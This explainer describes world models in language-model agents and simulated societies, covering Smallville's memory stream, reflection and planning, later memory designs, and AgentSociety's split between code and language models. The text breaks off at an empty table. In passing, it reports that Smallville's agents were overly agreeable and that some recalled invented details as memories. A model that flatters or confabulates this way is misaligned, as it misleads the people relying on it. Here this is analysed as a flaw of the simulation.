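# Implicit and separately trained world models in language-model agents and social simulations

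## What a world model is and where an agent can keep one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a component or body of knowledge used to predict how a situation will change, given what someone does in it. Engineers have long built such models for robots and game-playing programs. World models now also matter for simulated societies, in which large language models (neural networks that predict text, like those behind ChatGPT) play the parts of people who gossip, trade and vote. Most of these simulations have no separate component for prediction. A simulated person relies on the language model itself, a written memory, and conclusions the language model draws from that memory. Other designers train a separate predictor and run it alongside an unchanged language model. The practical question is which arrangement better forecasts what people and societies will do.

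### State, action, transition, policy, rollout

Take the owner of a café who is thinking of putting up the price of a coffee. The *state* is the description of the situation that a prediction starts from: today's price, the number of customers, perhaps what the café across the road charges. The *action* is what the owner does, say adding 30 cents. The *transition function* is the rule that takes the state and the action and returns the next state or, since nobody can be sure how customers will respond, probabilities over possible next states:

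P(next state | state, action)

The bar means "given". In an invented example, the probability of 180 customers tomorrow, given 200 today and a rise of 30 cents, might be 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 spread over other outcomes.

The owner's *policy* determines whether to raise the price. A policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions, and an agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a robot or a program. The owner's policy might be a rule as crude as "raise the price whenever milk gets more expensive", and it need not use any predictions. To look ahead, the owner can apply the transition function to today's state, then to the state it predicts, and so on through a month of trading. This sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*. The owner can use rollouts to compare raising the price with leaving it unchanged before printing a new menu. Errors carry forward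 through a rollout because every step after the first starts from a prediction.

The owner never sees the whole state. For example, a rival may have just signed a lease around the corner. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, models this with a standard mathematical framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. The true state changes without the agent seeing it directly, the agent receives observations that depend on that state, and the policy picks an action based on the task and the history of observations and actions. In societies, the gap between the state and what can be observed is wide because much of what drives the next state (what people believe and intend) leaves no direct trace in any record.

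In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale on which the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. At the bottom is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later on. Calculating how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The café owner also needs a model that can predict the effects of a change, because the coffee has never cost 30 cents more.

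### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions about a hand-built world of toy blocks. Hand-built models could not handle realistic settings, however, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Learning then revived the idea, and around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats this as a modern form of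 Craik's intuition.

The current use of the term owes most to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an agent built in three parts. A vision network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network modeled P(next z | a, z, h), the probability of the next list given the action a, the current list z, and the network's running summary of the past, h. A controller chose the action. The vision and memory networks, which together formed the world model, had about 4.3 million and 422,000 parameters, while the controller had 867. The world model learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without using the score.

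Because the parts were separate, Ha and Schmidhuber could remove one and measure how much performance fell. On a car-racing game, the controller averaged 632 points with the vision network alone, 788 when they gave it an extra layer, and 906 when it also received the memory network's summary. Solving the game requires 900. In a second game, about dodging fireballs, they trained a controller entirely inside rollouts of the memory network, and it worked in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this as the first time anyone made such training work at scale from raw pixels, but traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber.

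### What a language model does, and what freezing one means

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the tokens before it. To write, it draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. That objective does not include states or actions, but the text is full of events, actions and consequences, as Zhu points out, so a model that predicts stories and reports about shops has to learn something about what customers do when prices rise.

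A *frozen* model is a trained model whose weights stay fixed when it is put to a new use. Its behaviour can still change, because its output depends on the input as well as the weights. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, a frozen language model predicts how AI experiments will turn out, with records of real experiments in its input. The system then tests a few of the top-rated proposals in real experiments and adds the outcomes to the records. The model's predictions for new proposals improve, though its weights don't change.

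### Four places for knowledge of the world

Suppose a language model plays the café's owner in a simulation. Knowledge of how customers behave can be stored in the model's weights, a text memory, hand-written code or a separately trained predictor.

Using the language model's weights as the world model takes the least work. The designer describes the café and the price rise in a prompt and asks the model what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, judged that this "rarely works out of the box" with the models then available. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites tests in which language models scored above 75 percent at identifying the right next state but rarely above 65 percent at getting a whole procedure right. Errors build up over the steps. If the weights hold no information about a particular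 neighbourhood, clever prompting will not supply it.

An agent can keep a world model in a text memory. The agent, or a program around it, writes down what happened and later puts the relevant notes back into the prompt. The inhabitants of the simulated town of Smallville keep track of their lives this way. Notes can record general rules as well as particular events. Li and colleagues describe WorldMind, a system that turns an agent's failures into written rules, such as that one must hold a knife before slicing. In another system, the agent briefly explores a new environment, summarizes its experience as causal rules, and keeps those rules in its prompt from then on.

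Hand-written environment code suits the parts of a world whose rules someone can state in full. When a customer buys a coffee, a few lines of program take the price out of the customer's purse and put it in the till. The result is the same every time, and anyone can inspect it. The difficulty is that nobody can write the corresponding lines for how regulars feel about a price rise. (Language models increasingly write such code themselves, which lowers the labour but leaves that difficulty in place.)

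The remaining option is to train a predictor on many records of a state, an action, and the state that followed. Li and colleagues report that such predictors reached single-step accuracy of about 99 percent in two structured text environments, one simulating household chores and the other elementary science. More data stopped helping in those environments at around 20,000 recorded episodes. In a more open-ended simulated web shop, accuracy was still rising at 70,000. A society is much more open-ended than a web shop, and researchers cannot rerun one to collect that many records.

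These places do not exclude one another. A single simulated café owner could draw on all four in the course of a morning.

### What makes a world model explicit

Li and colleagues define a text world model only by its function, which is to take a state and a candidate action and return a description of the next state. A prompted frozen model, a trained network or a program can all do this, so it is better to classify these designs by function than by whether they use a language model. A world model is *explicit* when it is a distinct component of this kind, so that someone can give it a state and an action, record its prediction and compare that with what happened. It is *implicit* when the agent acts without such a component and its knowledge of the world shows only in its behaviour.

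A separate world model may be a language model. *From Word to World* (2025) trains language models to predict next states and uses them as simulators from which other agents learn. In small environments, these models stay coherent over long runs, provided the training data cover enough of what the agents will try. The paper calls them "implicit", a word other writers also apply to anything a network stores in its weights, but they are explicit by the test of a separate interface. A frozen model can also serve as a world model. WebDreamer, a web-browsing system that Li and colleagues describe, prompts GPT-4o to predict what page each possible click would bring up and scores the clicks by those predictions. GPT-4o was not trained to predict web pages, but people can still check the predictions it writes out.

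The interface is useful when something goes wrong. Say the simulated owner raises the price and loses half of the regulars. If the language model went straight from situation to action, nobody can tell whether it predicted that the regulars would stay (a faulty prediction) or predicted that they would leave and raised the price anyway (a faulty policy). An explicit world model leaves a record of the prediction, which distinguishes the two faults. That record needs careful checking, though. Li and colleagues note that in the simulated web shop, a predicted page could closely match the true one in wording and meaning but still lack the one product that the agent had to buy.

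### Two ways to find a world model in a simulated society

*Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a broad survey of the field, links world models to simulated societies in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One option is to treat the entire simulation as a world model of society. The state is then the whole town at a given moment, including everyone's memories. An action is a change the experimenter makes, such as a tax, and the transition is a day of running all the inhabitants. Ding and colleagues place eight pieces of work under this heading, among them simulations of social networks, of an economy and of the strategy game Werewolf. They credit six only with "stylized facts", an economist's term for broad regularities that many real cases share. They credit the other two with predictions. These are S3, which simulates how messages spread through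 a social network, and a study of how networks form among language-model agents. Reproducing a regularity that economists already know is much easier than forecasting an event, and at the time of the survey most of these systems had been tested only on known regularities.

The other way is to look at the individual agents. Each stores observations as text, retrieves them when deciding what to do, and so forms a world model of its own surroundings. Ding and colleagues list four such systems. In one, Agent-Pro, a game-playing agent turns its record of play into written "beliefs" about the game and the other players, then uses them to choose its next move. In another, GovSim, agents who share a limited resource learn about one another's strategies through conversation and generalize from what they hear.

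A simulation could be a poor model of society even if its inhabitants have excellent private models. Many people in real economies have mistaken ideas about the economy, and a faithful simulation would have to reproduce their mistakes. Another option is to train a social world model directly to predict beliefs or social situations. Such a model need not contain any inhabitants.

### The argument that a language model already is a world model

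Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, rejects the choice between language models and world models. On this view every language model is a world model of a very restricted kind. The argument consists of filling in the definition:

- The state is the text so far, so the set of possible states is the set of all finite sequences of tokens.
- The action is the choice of the next token.
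- The transition appends that token to the text, with probability 1.
- The language model supplies the policy, P(next token | text so far).

Language models meet every condition in the definition of a world model. World models in general can also have continuous states and respond to actions from outside, so language models are a proper subset of them.

In the café, the transition function held all the knowledge about customers, and the policy could be crude. In a language model, the policy holds all the knowledge, because the transition only appends a token, which requires none. Consider the text "The owner raised the price. By Friday half the regulars had gone." The first sentence describes the owner's action and the second describes the world's response, but the language model produces both in the same way, token by token. It acts as both the agent and the simulator of the agent's surroundings,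 and Dubois regards this merger as a defining feature of language models.

A designer can pull the two roles apart again by dividing the text into whole entries. Zhu considers transcripts that alternate between what an agent observed and what it did. The probability of an action together with the observation that follows it then splits into two factors:

P(action, next observation | history, task) = P(action | history, task) × P(next observation | history, action, task)

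The factor for the action is a policy, and the factor for the observation is a transition function defined in terms of what the agent can see. A single network learns both by predicting tokens. It acts as the policy when the transcript stops just before an action, and as the transition function when it stops just before an observation.

The formal argument puts language models and world models in one mathematical family, but it leaves open whether a given language model represents customers accurately. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2024) had already classed language models as world models, but with the roles reversed. It starts from a general function that predicts the next state from past observations and an action, and for language models it drops the action. The network is then the transition function and there is no agent, whereas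 for Dubois the network is the policy and there is hardly any world. Both descriptions fit, which suggests that the formalism constrains very little. A language model trained on random strings would also satisfy Dubois's definition.

According to *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), a language model approximates a distribution over tokens, while a world model approximates the dynamics of underlying states, and a model can give high probability to real text and still get cause and effect wrong. Yann LeCun, quoted by Brown University (2026), wants a model that predicts the world after an action so that an agent can plan with it, and he regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. Dubois agrees that current language models fall short of that goal and disputes only that reaching it requires abandoning the approach.

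Dubois also lists the limits of working only in text. A language model's states can only be sequences of tokens, it moves one token at a time, it learns from raw text instead of from records of actions and their results, and its architecture was designed for discrete symbols. The remaining limit, which affects simulated people most directly, is that a language model recomputes its state from the text in front of it at every step, whereas a general world model can store its state as a variable. If the price of the coffee is no longer in that text, the model can't recover it from its weights, and the owner may quote a different price tomorrow unless something outside the model has recorded the old one.

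## How generative agents hold their world in memory and reflection

Each inhabitant of the simulated town of Smallville has a memory kept outside the language model, as a running list of notes in plain English. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated the town with 25 simulated people and used one frozen language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to play them all. Each inhabitant starts with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's says that he is a pharmacist who loves his family, knows the old couple next door and talks local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory. Because the model is frozen, anything John learns after that must also be stored as text.

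Park and colleagues use the term *generative agent* for a language model with routines around it for memory, reflection and planning. They caution that describing agents as doing things and going places is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

### The memory stream

The list of notes is called the *memory stream*. Each entry has a description, a creation time and the time the agent last retrieved it. Most entries are observations, usually of mundane things, such as that Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, is setting out the pastries, or that the refrigerator is empty. In the Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) shows part of Isabella's stream in which a line about Giorgio playing the piano appears three times in a row.

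The memory stream soon becomes too long for the prompt, and irrelevant entries can distract the model even when they fit. Summarizing the whole stream works badly. When the agent Isabella was asked about her passions and answered from such a summary, she talked about collaborations and a clean, well-organized café. She gave a more personal answer from a few well-chosen memories, talking about making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

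To choose those memories, the program scores every entry in the stream:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The language model assigns it when the memory enters the stream, following a prompt that puts brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
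- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. Texts on related subjects score higher.

The program then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It adds them with equal weights, ranks the memories by the sum, and puts the highest-ranked ones in the prompt until no more fit.

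Suppose someone asks Isabella what she is excited about, and her stream holds only three memories. The hours, ratings and similarities below are invented, with rescaled values in brackets.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 20 | 0.905 (0.49) | 7 (0.83) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.32 |
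| Maria told Isabella about her crush on Klaus | 40 | 0.818 (0.00) | 8 (1.00) | 0.35 (0.25) | 1.25 |

The party ranks first and the counter last. If the question were whether the counter is clean, with similarities of 0.80 for the counter and 0.20 for the other two, the counter would rank first with a score of 2.00, followed by the party at 1.32 and Maria's crush at 1.00.

At a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a memory takes nearly six days to lose half its recency, so the raw values barely change in a two-day simulation. Rescaling stretches that small difference to the full range. In the table, 39 hours of age therefore count as much as the difference between wiping a counter and hearing a friend's secret. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes it easier to find again. The formula has no term for whether a memory is still true.

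### Reflection and planning

Observations alone support generalizations poorly. When a user asked the student Klaus Mueller which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, an agent with only observations picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever saw each other in passing. To do better, Klaus needed to have concluded that he cares about research and that Maria does too. Park and colleagues call such a conclusion a *reflection*, and the program produces reflections in four steps:

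1. It adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. That takes about 75 events as dull as tidying a room, or 19 as stirring as asking out a crush. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day.
2. It shows the language model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
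3. It uses each question as a query and retrieves the memories that score highest for it, earlier reflections included.
4. It asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it, and stores them in the stream with pointers to that evidence.

One result was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections like this available, he chose Maria.

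Reflections are the closest thing Smallville's agents have to learned knowledge of how particular people behave. Without reflections, the agent Maria could not think what to give Wolfgang for his birthday, although she had talked with him many times. With them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, which amounts to predicting what he would like. But reflections can build on other reflections, and those at the top of the tree are several inferences removed from anything the agent observed.

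Planning keeps agents from repeating activities they have already done. When the model was prompted moment by moment, it had Klaus eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1, because lunch was plausible at each of those times. The program therefore asks the model each morning to outline the day in five to eight broad steps, then breaks the outline into hour-long blocks and those blocks into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Each entry has a place, a starting time and a duration, and is stored in the memory stream with the agent's other memories.

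At every time step, the program also checks whether the agent should react to what it has just seen. For example, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy out walking. The program retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including that he likes to walk when he is thinking about music, and the model suggests that John ask Eddy how his composition is going. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation, drawing on each speaker's memories of the other.

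Planning in Smallville is part of the policy, in the terms of the previous section. A plan somewhat resembles a rollout, but it lists only the agent's own actions. Klaus's plan to read at his desk from nine until noon, for example, includes no prediction of whether a friend will knock, and the program never compares plans by their likely results.

### Where the world model is

Park and colleagues represented the town as a tree, which they built by hand. The root is the whole town, houses and shops branch off it, rooms branch off those, and the leaves are objects. A stove attached to a kitchen in the tree becomes the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen" in a prompt. A server records each agent's location, action and the object it is using, and sends whatever is within an agent's visual range to that agent's memory.

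Each agent has its own copy of part of this tree. The copy starts with the agent's home, its workplace and the shops it usually visits, and grows as the agent moves about. The copy of a place stops updating when the agent leaves, so if someone empties the café's refrigerator after Isabella goes home, her tree still has food in it until she comes back. To decide where an action should happen, the program works down the agent's copy and prompts the language model to choose the most suitable area at each level. For Eddy's stroll, the choices were his family's house and then its garden. Ordinary path-finding code from video games then walks him there.

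The language model, rather than code, determines how actions change objects. When the agent Isabella makes espresso for a customer, the program prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state, and the machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The model is serving as a transition function, because it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Park and colleagues do not use that term. They describe the mechanism in a few lines and never test it separately.

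That query gives Smallville an explicit model of its objects by the previous section's test, since anyone could submit a thousand pairs of objects and actions and score the answers. Smallville's model of its society is implicit, because no comparable query predicts what people will do. To find out how Maria will respond to an invitation, the program has to run the Maria agent. Isabella's expectations of Maria are spread across Isabella's memories and the language model's weights.

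A user can also change the state directly, such as by setting Isabella's stove to "burning". She notices at the next step, turns it off and cooks breakfast again. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a later paper, describes test environments written as structured text files. A language model, which the paper explicitly calls the world model, interprets the state, carries out actions and enforces the rules.

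### What the raters judged

Park and colleagues tested the agents by interviewing them at the end of two game days, with 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The researchers recruited 100 raters online. Each rater watched a replay of one agent's life, had access to its memory stream, and ranked five answers to each question from most to least believable. The researchers then converted the rankings into scores using a rating system related to the one used in chess.

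| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers playing the agent | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The largest drop, 4.43 points, came from removing observations after reflections and plans had already been removed. Removing reflections from the full design cut the score by 3.01 points. However, the reduced versions answered from memories that the full design had accumulated over the two days, and Park and colleagues think the true gaps are larger. They also report that the full design beat the version without memory by eight standard deviations, but a standard deviation in this rating system measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much individual answers vary.

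The raters judged believability rather than predictive accuracy, which nobody could have checked because there is no real Isabella to compare the agent's answers with. Later agents built from interviews with real people allow that comparison. The crowdworkers' fourth place shows how much believability and accuracy can differ. Theirs were the only answers written by people, yet raters found them less believable than those of a language model with a list of notes. The workers may have put in little effort. Park and colleagues intended their answers as a basic standard of competence and had to replace four of the 25 sets for poor quality.

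The second test followed the whole town. At the start only Isabella knew about her party, and two days later 13 of the 25 agents did. News of Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor spread from one agent to eight. When agents claimed to have heard either piece of news, Park and colleagues traced every claim to a conversation in the agent's memory stream. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Isabella had invited 12 agents, and five came. Three of the other seven cited conflicts, including the painter Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

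These numbers show that news can travel from one memory stream to another and still affect behaviour a day later. The study had no real town for comparison, so we can't tell whether the news spread at a realistic speed or whether five guests out of 12 is a good forecast. The simulation also ran only once at this scale, over two game days, and cost thousands of dollars.

### Errors about the town

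Many of the mistakes Park and colleagues list concern how the town works. The college dormitory has a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while someone else was using it. Dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, so the language model applied a rule that is usually right to a building where it was wrong. Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would add the missing fact to the room's state.

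The shops close at around five, but a few agents went in later. They wrongly expected the shops to be open, and the environment let them in. A few lines of code would have locked the doors, and an agent that found a door locked could have used that observation to correct its expectation.

The agent Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. The neighbour only shared a name with the eighteenth-century economist, whose biography came from the language model's weights. Another agent, Isabella, correctly recalled that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day. Nobody had told her this, yet her prediction reads just like a memory.

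Retrieval caused other errors. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but wasn't sure there was a party. His memory stream contained both facts, but only one was retrieved into the prompt, so the model started from an incomplete state. More knowledge could also make agents' choices worse. As agents learned about more places, some began having lunch at the bar, which Park and colleagues had intended for later in the day.

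The agents were also too agreeable, probably because developers had trained the language model to be polite and helpful. Isabella rarely refused suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she later claimed an interest in literature that she had picked up from other agents. This is a fault in Isabella's policy, but it is also a fault in the world model for anyone using the town to predict how opinions spread, because agents who seldom say no will reach agreement too easily.

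Raters judging believability may miss such faults or even reward them. In experiments with generative agents reported in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), some invented details made the simulation more realistic by filling gaps in its logic.

### Memory designs in 2025 and 2026

The original scheme is still in use. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the cycle of observing, retrieving, reflecting and planning in its simulations of social events, and also trains the agents on preferences. The episodic memory in Mesa-LLM, a library for building simulations, uses the same decay of 0.995 and the same rescaling (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). It does not include relevance yet, so agents that use it retrieve the same memories whatever the situation. According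 to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), nearly every design since 2023 has refined or replaced one component of the formula.

Much of that work deals with facts that go out of date. Smallville's memory stream adds entries but never removes them. If a friend moves from Berlin to Lisbon, both addresses stay in the stream, and the old one can rank higher in retrieval if it has a higher importance score. Sheverev and colleagues describe several remedies. Zep stores with each fact the time it became true and the time it stopped being true. A-MEM rewrites the descriptions of related old notes when a new one arrives. Memory-R1 trains an agent by trial and error to add, update or delete memories or leave them unchanged, and it beat strong earlier systems after training on only about 152 question-and-answer pairs. Nemori stores an episode only if it is surprising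 given what the agent already knows. Judging surprise requires a prediction, so Nemori uses a rudimentary world model to decide what to store.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, treat memory as a life cycle of building, maintaining, retrieving, merging and forgetting. They also compare text memories with those held in a model's weights or internal activity, which are harder to inspect and correct. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) notes that reflection adds summaries without limiting the number of stored traces, so someone still has to decide which originals to retire.

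There is less evidence for elaborate retrieval than its popularity suggests. *GATSim* (2025), a simulator of urban travel, adds matching by keyword, place and time, which suits choosing a route at a particular time of day. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the three-part score to coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. Over eight tasks, agents using it repeated an average of 0.375 fewer tool calls than agents that simply kept the newest items. That difference could easily be due to chance, and rating importance took 285 extra calls to the model. Eight coding tasks can't settle how simulated people should remember, but *The Energy Society* (2026) cites earlier work by Dai and colleagues in which plain logs of actions were enough for rich social dynamics in simpler settings.

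The choice of formula affects what simulated people do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has students build a bias towards negative memories into an agent and compare its effect with that of a personality prompt. Both change the agent's behaviour. Park and colleagues set the decay rate, the equal weights and the threshold of 150 by hand, so a forecast from a simulated town like theirs would partly reflect those choices.

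Reflection has drawn the most criticism. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies its central risk as self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a false conclusion and never tests it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found this error in records of Reflexion, an agent that writes itself a note after each failed attempt at a task. In 16 of the 50 household tasks that required notes, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes in those 16 tasks mentioned the task's object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct instructions reappeared at every attempt.

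Dixit and colleagues then erased the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, after previously needing seven and eight tries. It failed the other 14 even without notes, so false memories were only part of the problem. The records came from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model used in Smallville. The newer gpt-4o-mini named the right object every time but still solved only two of the tasks.

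The problem persists in newer models. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that store raw records of what happened with agents that store rules and summaries drawn from those records. They used three language models and three simulated environments (household chores, a web shop and elementary science). Raw records gave a higher success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment, and the other two were close. Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule leads to faulty actions, which are recorded in memory, and the model then draws the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule doesn't help if the record remains. Their alternative keeps the raw records, writes new guidance for each task when past results suggest it will help, and discards the guidance afterwards. This method came first in seven of the nine combinations.

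Unlike those agents, simulated people mostly don't have tasks with right answers. Real people hold on to false conclusions about their neighbours for years, so an agent that does the same may be more lifelike. For forecasting, though, the agent would need to hold the same false conclusions as real people, and an error that a language model made on the first day and kept repeating isn't based on what any real person believes.

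One safeguard is to require evidence for each reflection. Smallville's reflections cite the memories behind them, but the program never checks that those memories support the conclusion. *CityReal* (2026), a city simulator, has a stricter process. At the end of each day, the language model proposes up to four reflections per agent, and the program compares them with related earlier ones. It merges those that agree, adding the new evidence to the old entry, and does not store proposals with little support as separate entries. Each agent can keep at most 100 reflections.

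*MemoryForge* (2026) generates a whole life of memories for an agent to start with. It summarizes routine years briefly in the first person and plays out selected episodes turn by turn. This gives the agent much more to draw on than John Lin's single paragraph, but the memories are synthetic, so the added detail is not evidence of how real people behave.

*ScioMind* (2026), a simulator of opinion change, handles some of the work outside the language model. Its agents write a reflection after every step, and these reflections feed into a numerical anchor for each agent's beliefs. One version of the anchor is a running average of past and present beliefs, which gives an explicit rule for how earlier opinions restrain later ones. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which classes Smallville's method as "memory-based state tracking", recommends going further by keeping commitments and relationships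 in a compact social state. A generator would write the dialogue, and a separate updater would make each change to the state so that researchers can log and replay the changes.

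## How city and society simulators divide the world between code and language models

Some of Smallville's agents walked into closed shops because nobody had written a rule to lock the doors. Larger simulators have many such rules. Code moves the cars, adjusts the prices and delivers the messages, while language models with memories generate the inhabitants' feelings, desires and decisions. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this division. A simulation that relied only on a language model's knowledge would drift from reality through "hallucinations" (confident falsehoods), and language models can't guarantee exact arithmetic. With the objective world in code, agent designers can concentrate on "subjective human behavioral logic".

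AgentSociety comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the journal *iFuture* accepted Piao and colleagues' revised paper in July 2026. The simulator covers movement, conversation, work and spending in one city, so it shows in detail which parts code handles and which parts a language model handles.

### Inside an AgentSociety resident

Each resident has a fixed profile, which includes age, education and personality, and a changing status, which includes mood, needs, finances and relationships. The language model updates the mood by choosing a word to describe it, writing a one-sentence thought, and rating six emotions (sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise) from 0 to 10. It also rates the resident's attitude to particular topics from 0 to 10. Needs follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, from hunger and rest up to safety and company. A memory stream like Smallville's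 records events and what the resident thought of each one.

The language model writes a plan to satisfy a resident's most urgent need. A lonely resident might plan to see a friend on Friday evening, with steps for setting a time, choosing a café and going there. The program passes each action to a module for movement, social contact or money.

These ratings go into the next prompt, and the language model determines what effect they have. No formula converts a fear rating of 7, for example, into a probability of staying at home.

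Movement shows the handover to code most clearly. The language model chooses a type of place, say a café, and how far the resident is willing to travel, given the weather and the resident's age. A formula known as a gravity model then picks the café:

P(j) = (S_j / D_j^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_k^β)

Here P(j) is the probability of going to place j, S_j is its attractiveness, D_j is its distance, and β determines how strongly distance deters people. The sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose two equally attractive cafés are one and two kilometres away, and β is 2. Their relative weights are 1 and 1/4, so the resident goes to the nearer one with probability 0.8. The formula avoids a call to the language model and builds in a regularity that researchers found in real travel long before language models existed.

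### Streets, messages and money

The road network comes from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and the shops and other destinations come from SafeGraph, a data company. Drivers accelerate and change lanes according to standard traffic equations, pedestrians wait at signals, buses keep to timetables, and the nearest available taxi answers a call. Each way of travelling takes time and costs money.

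Residents have ties to relatives, friends and colleagues, and each tie has a strength from 0 to 100. The language model chooses whom to contact and writes the message. A delivery system designed for networks of household and industrial devices then carries it. A component called the supervisor can block messages, suspend accounts or cut ties, as a social media company might. The supervisor normally follows rules that the experimenter writes, but in one experiment a language model judged which messages were inflammatory.

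AgentSociety's economy builds on EconAgent, an earlier simulator in which language-model agents decide how much to work and spend. The language model likewise supplies each resident's propensity to work and propensity to consume, and code calculates the resulting income, tax and spending budget. In a simplified, invented example, a full month's work pays $4,000 and a resident's propensity to work is 0.9. The firm pays the resident $3,600, the government takes $600 in tax, and a propensity to consume of 0.6 gives a spending budget of $1,800 from the remaining $3,000. Firms then adjust wages and prices to supply and demand, and banks set interest rates by the Taylor rule, which ties them to inflation and the state of the economy.

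Piao and colleagues credit EconAgent with reproducing known economic regularities. They also list what their own simulated economy lacks, including unemployment, wage bargaining, competition between firms and shocks to the supply of goods. Without unemployment, the simulation is of limited use to a finance ministry studying recessions.

In *SimCity* (2025), language models play the firms, the government and the central bank as well as the households, while code runs the markets where they meet. A language model therefore sets the interest rate, which follows a formula in AgentSociety. This may suit simulations of a crisis in which central bankers abandon their usual rule, but it means researchers can't work out the central bank's behaviour from an equation.

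### What 10,000 agents do all day

Piao and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 agents with 5 million interactions, about 500 per agent per day. Most of these interactions are requests for information from the city, such as where the agent is now. On a typical day, these requests make up about 466 of an agent's roughly 492 interactions. The agent also sends about nine messages, changes something in the city four times and changes something in the economy three times.

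Language models set the limit on size. In a test with 10,000 agents, an average call to the language model (DeepSeek-V3) took eight seconds and a call to the environment 0.03 seconds. The coded city could move a million travellers in 0.17 seconds per step. Designers who want bigger populations therefore look for ways to call the language model less:

- *OpenCity* (2024) groups similar agents so that they can share parts of their prompts, and schedules the requests efficiently. It reports a 600-fold gain and simulates 10,000 agents hour by hour in six cities.
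- OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit, handles up to a million agents. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, many of them are inactive at any moment, and some actions need no language model at all.
- Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *CityBehavEx*, replace language-model calls for individual actions with established models of human movement and small trained networks that score how well an activity suits a person's profile and schedule. They ran 100,000 agents for 75 days in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

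Each of these methods changes what a simulated person consists of. CityBehavEx, for instance, moves much of the person's decision-making out of the language model and into components that researchers can test separately.

### Five experiments in AgentSociety

| Experiment | Main result | Comparison with reality |
|---|---|---|
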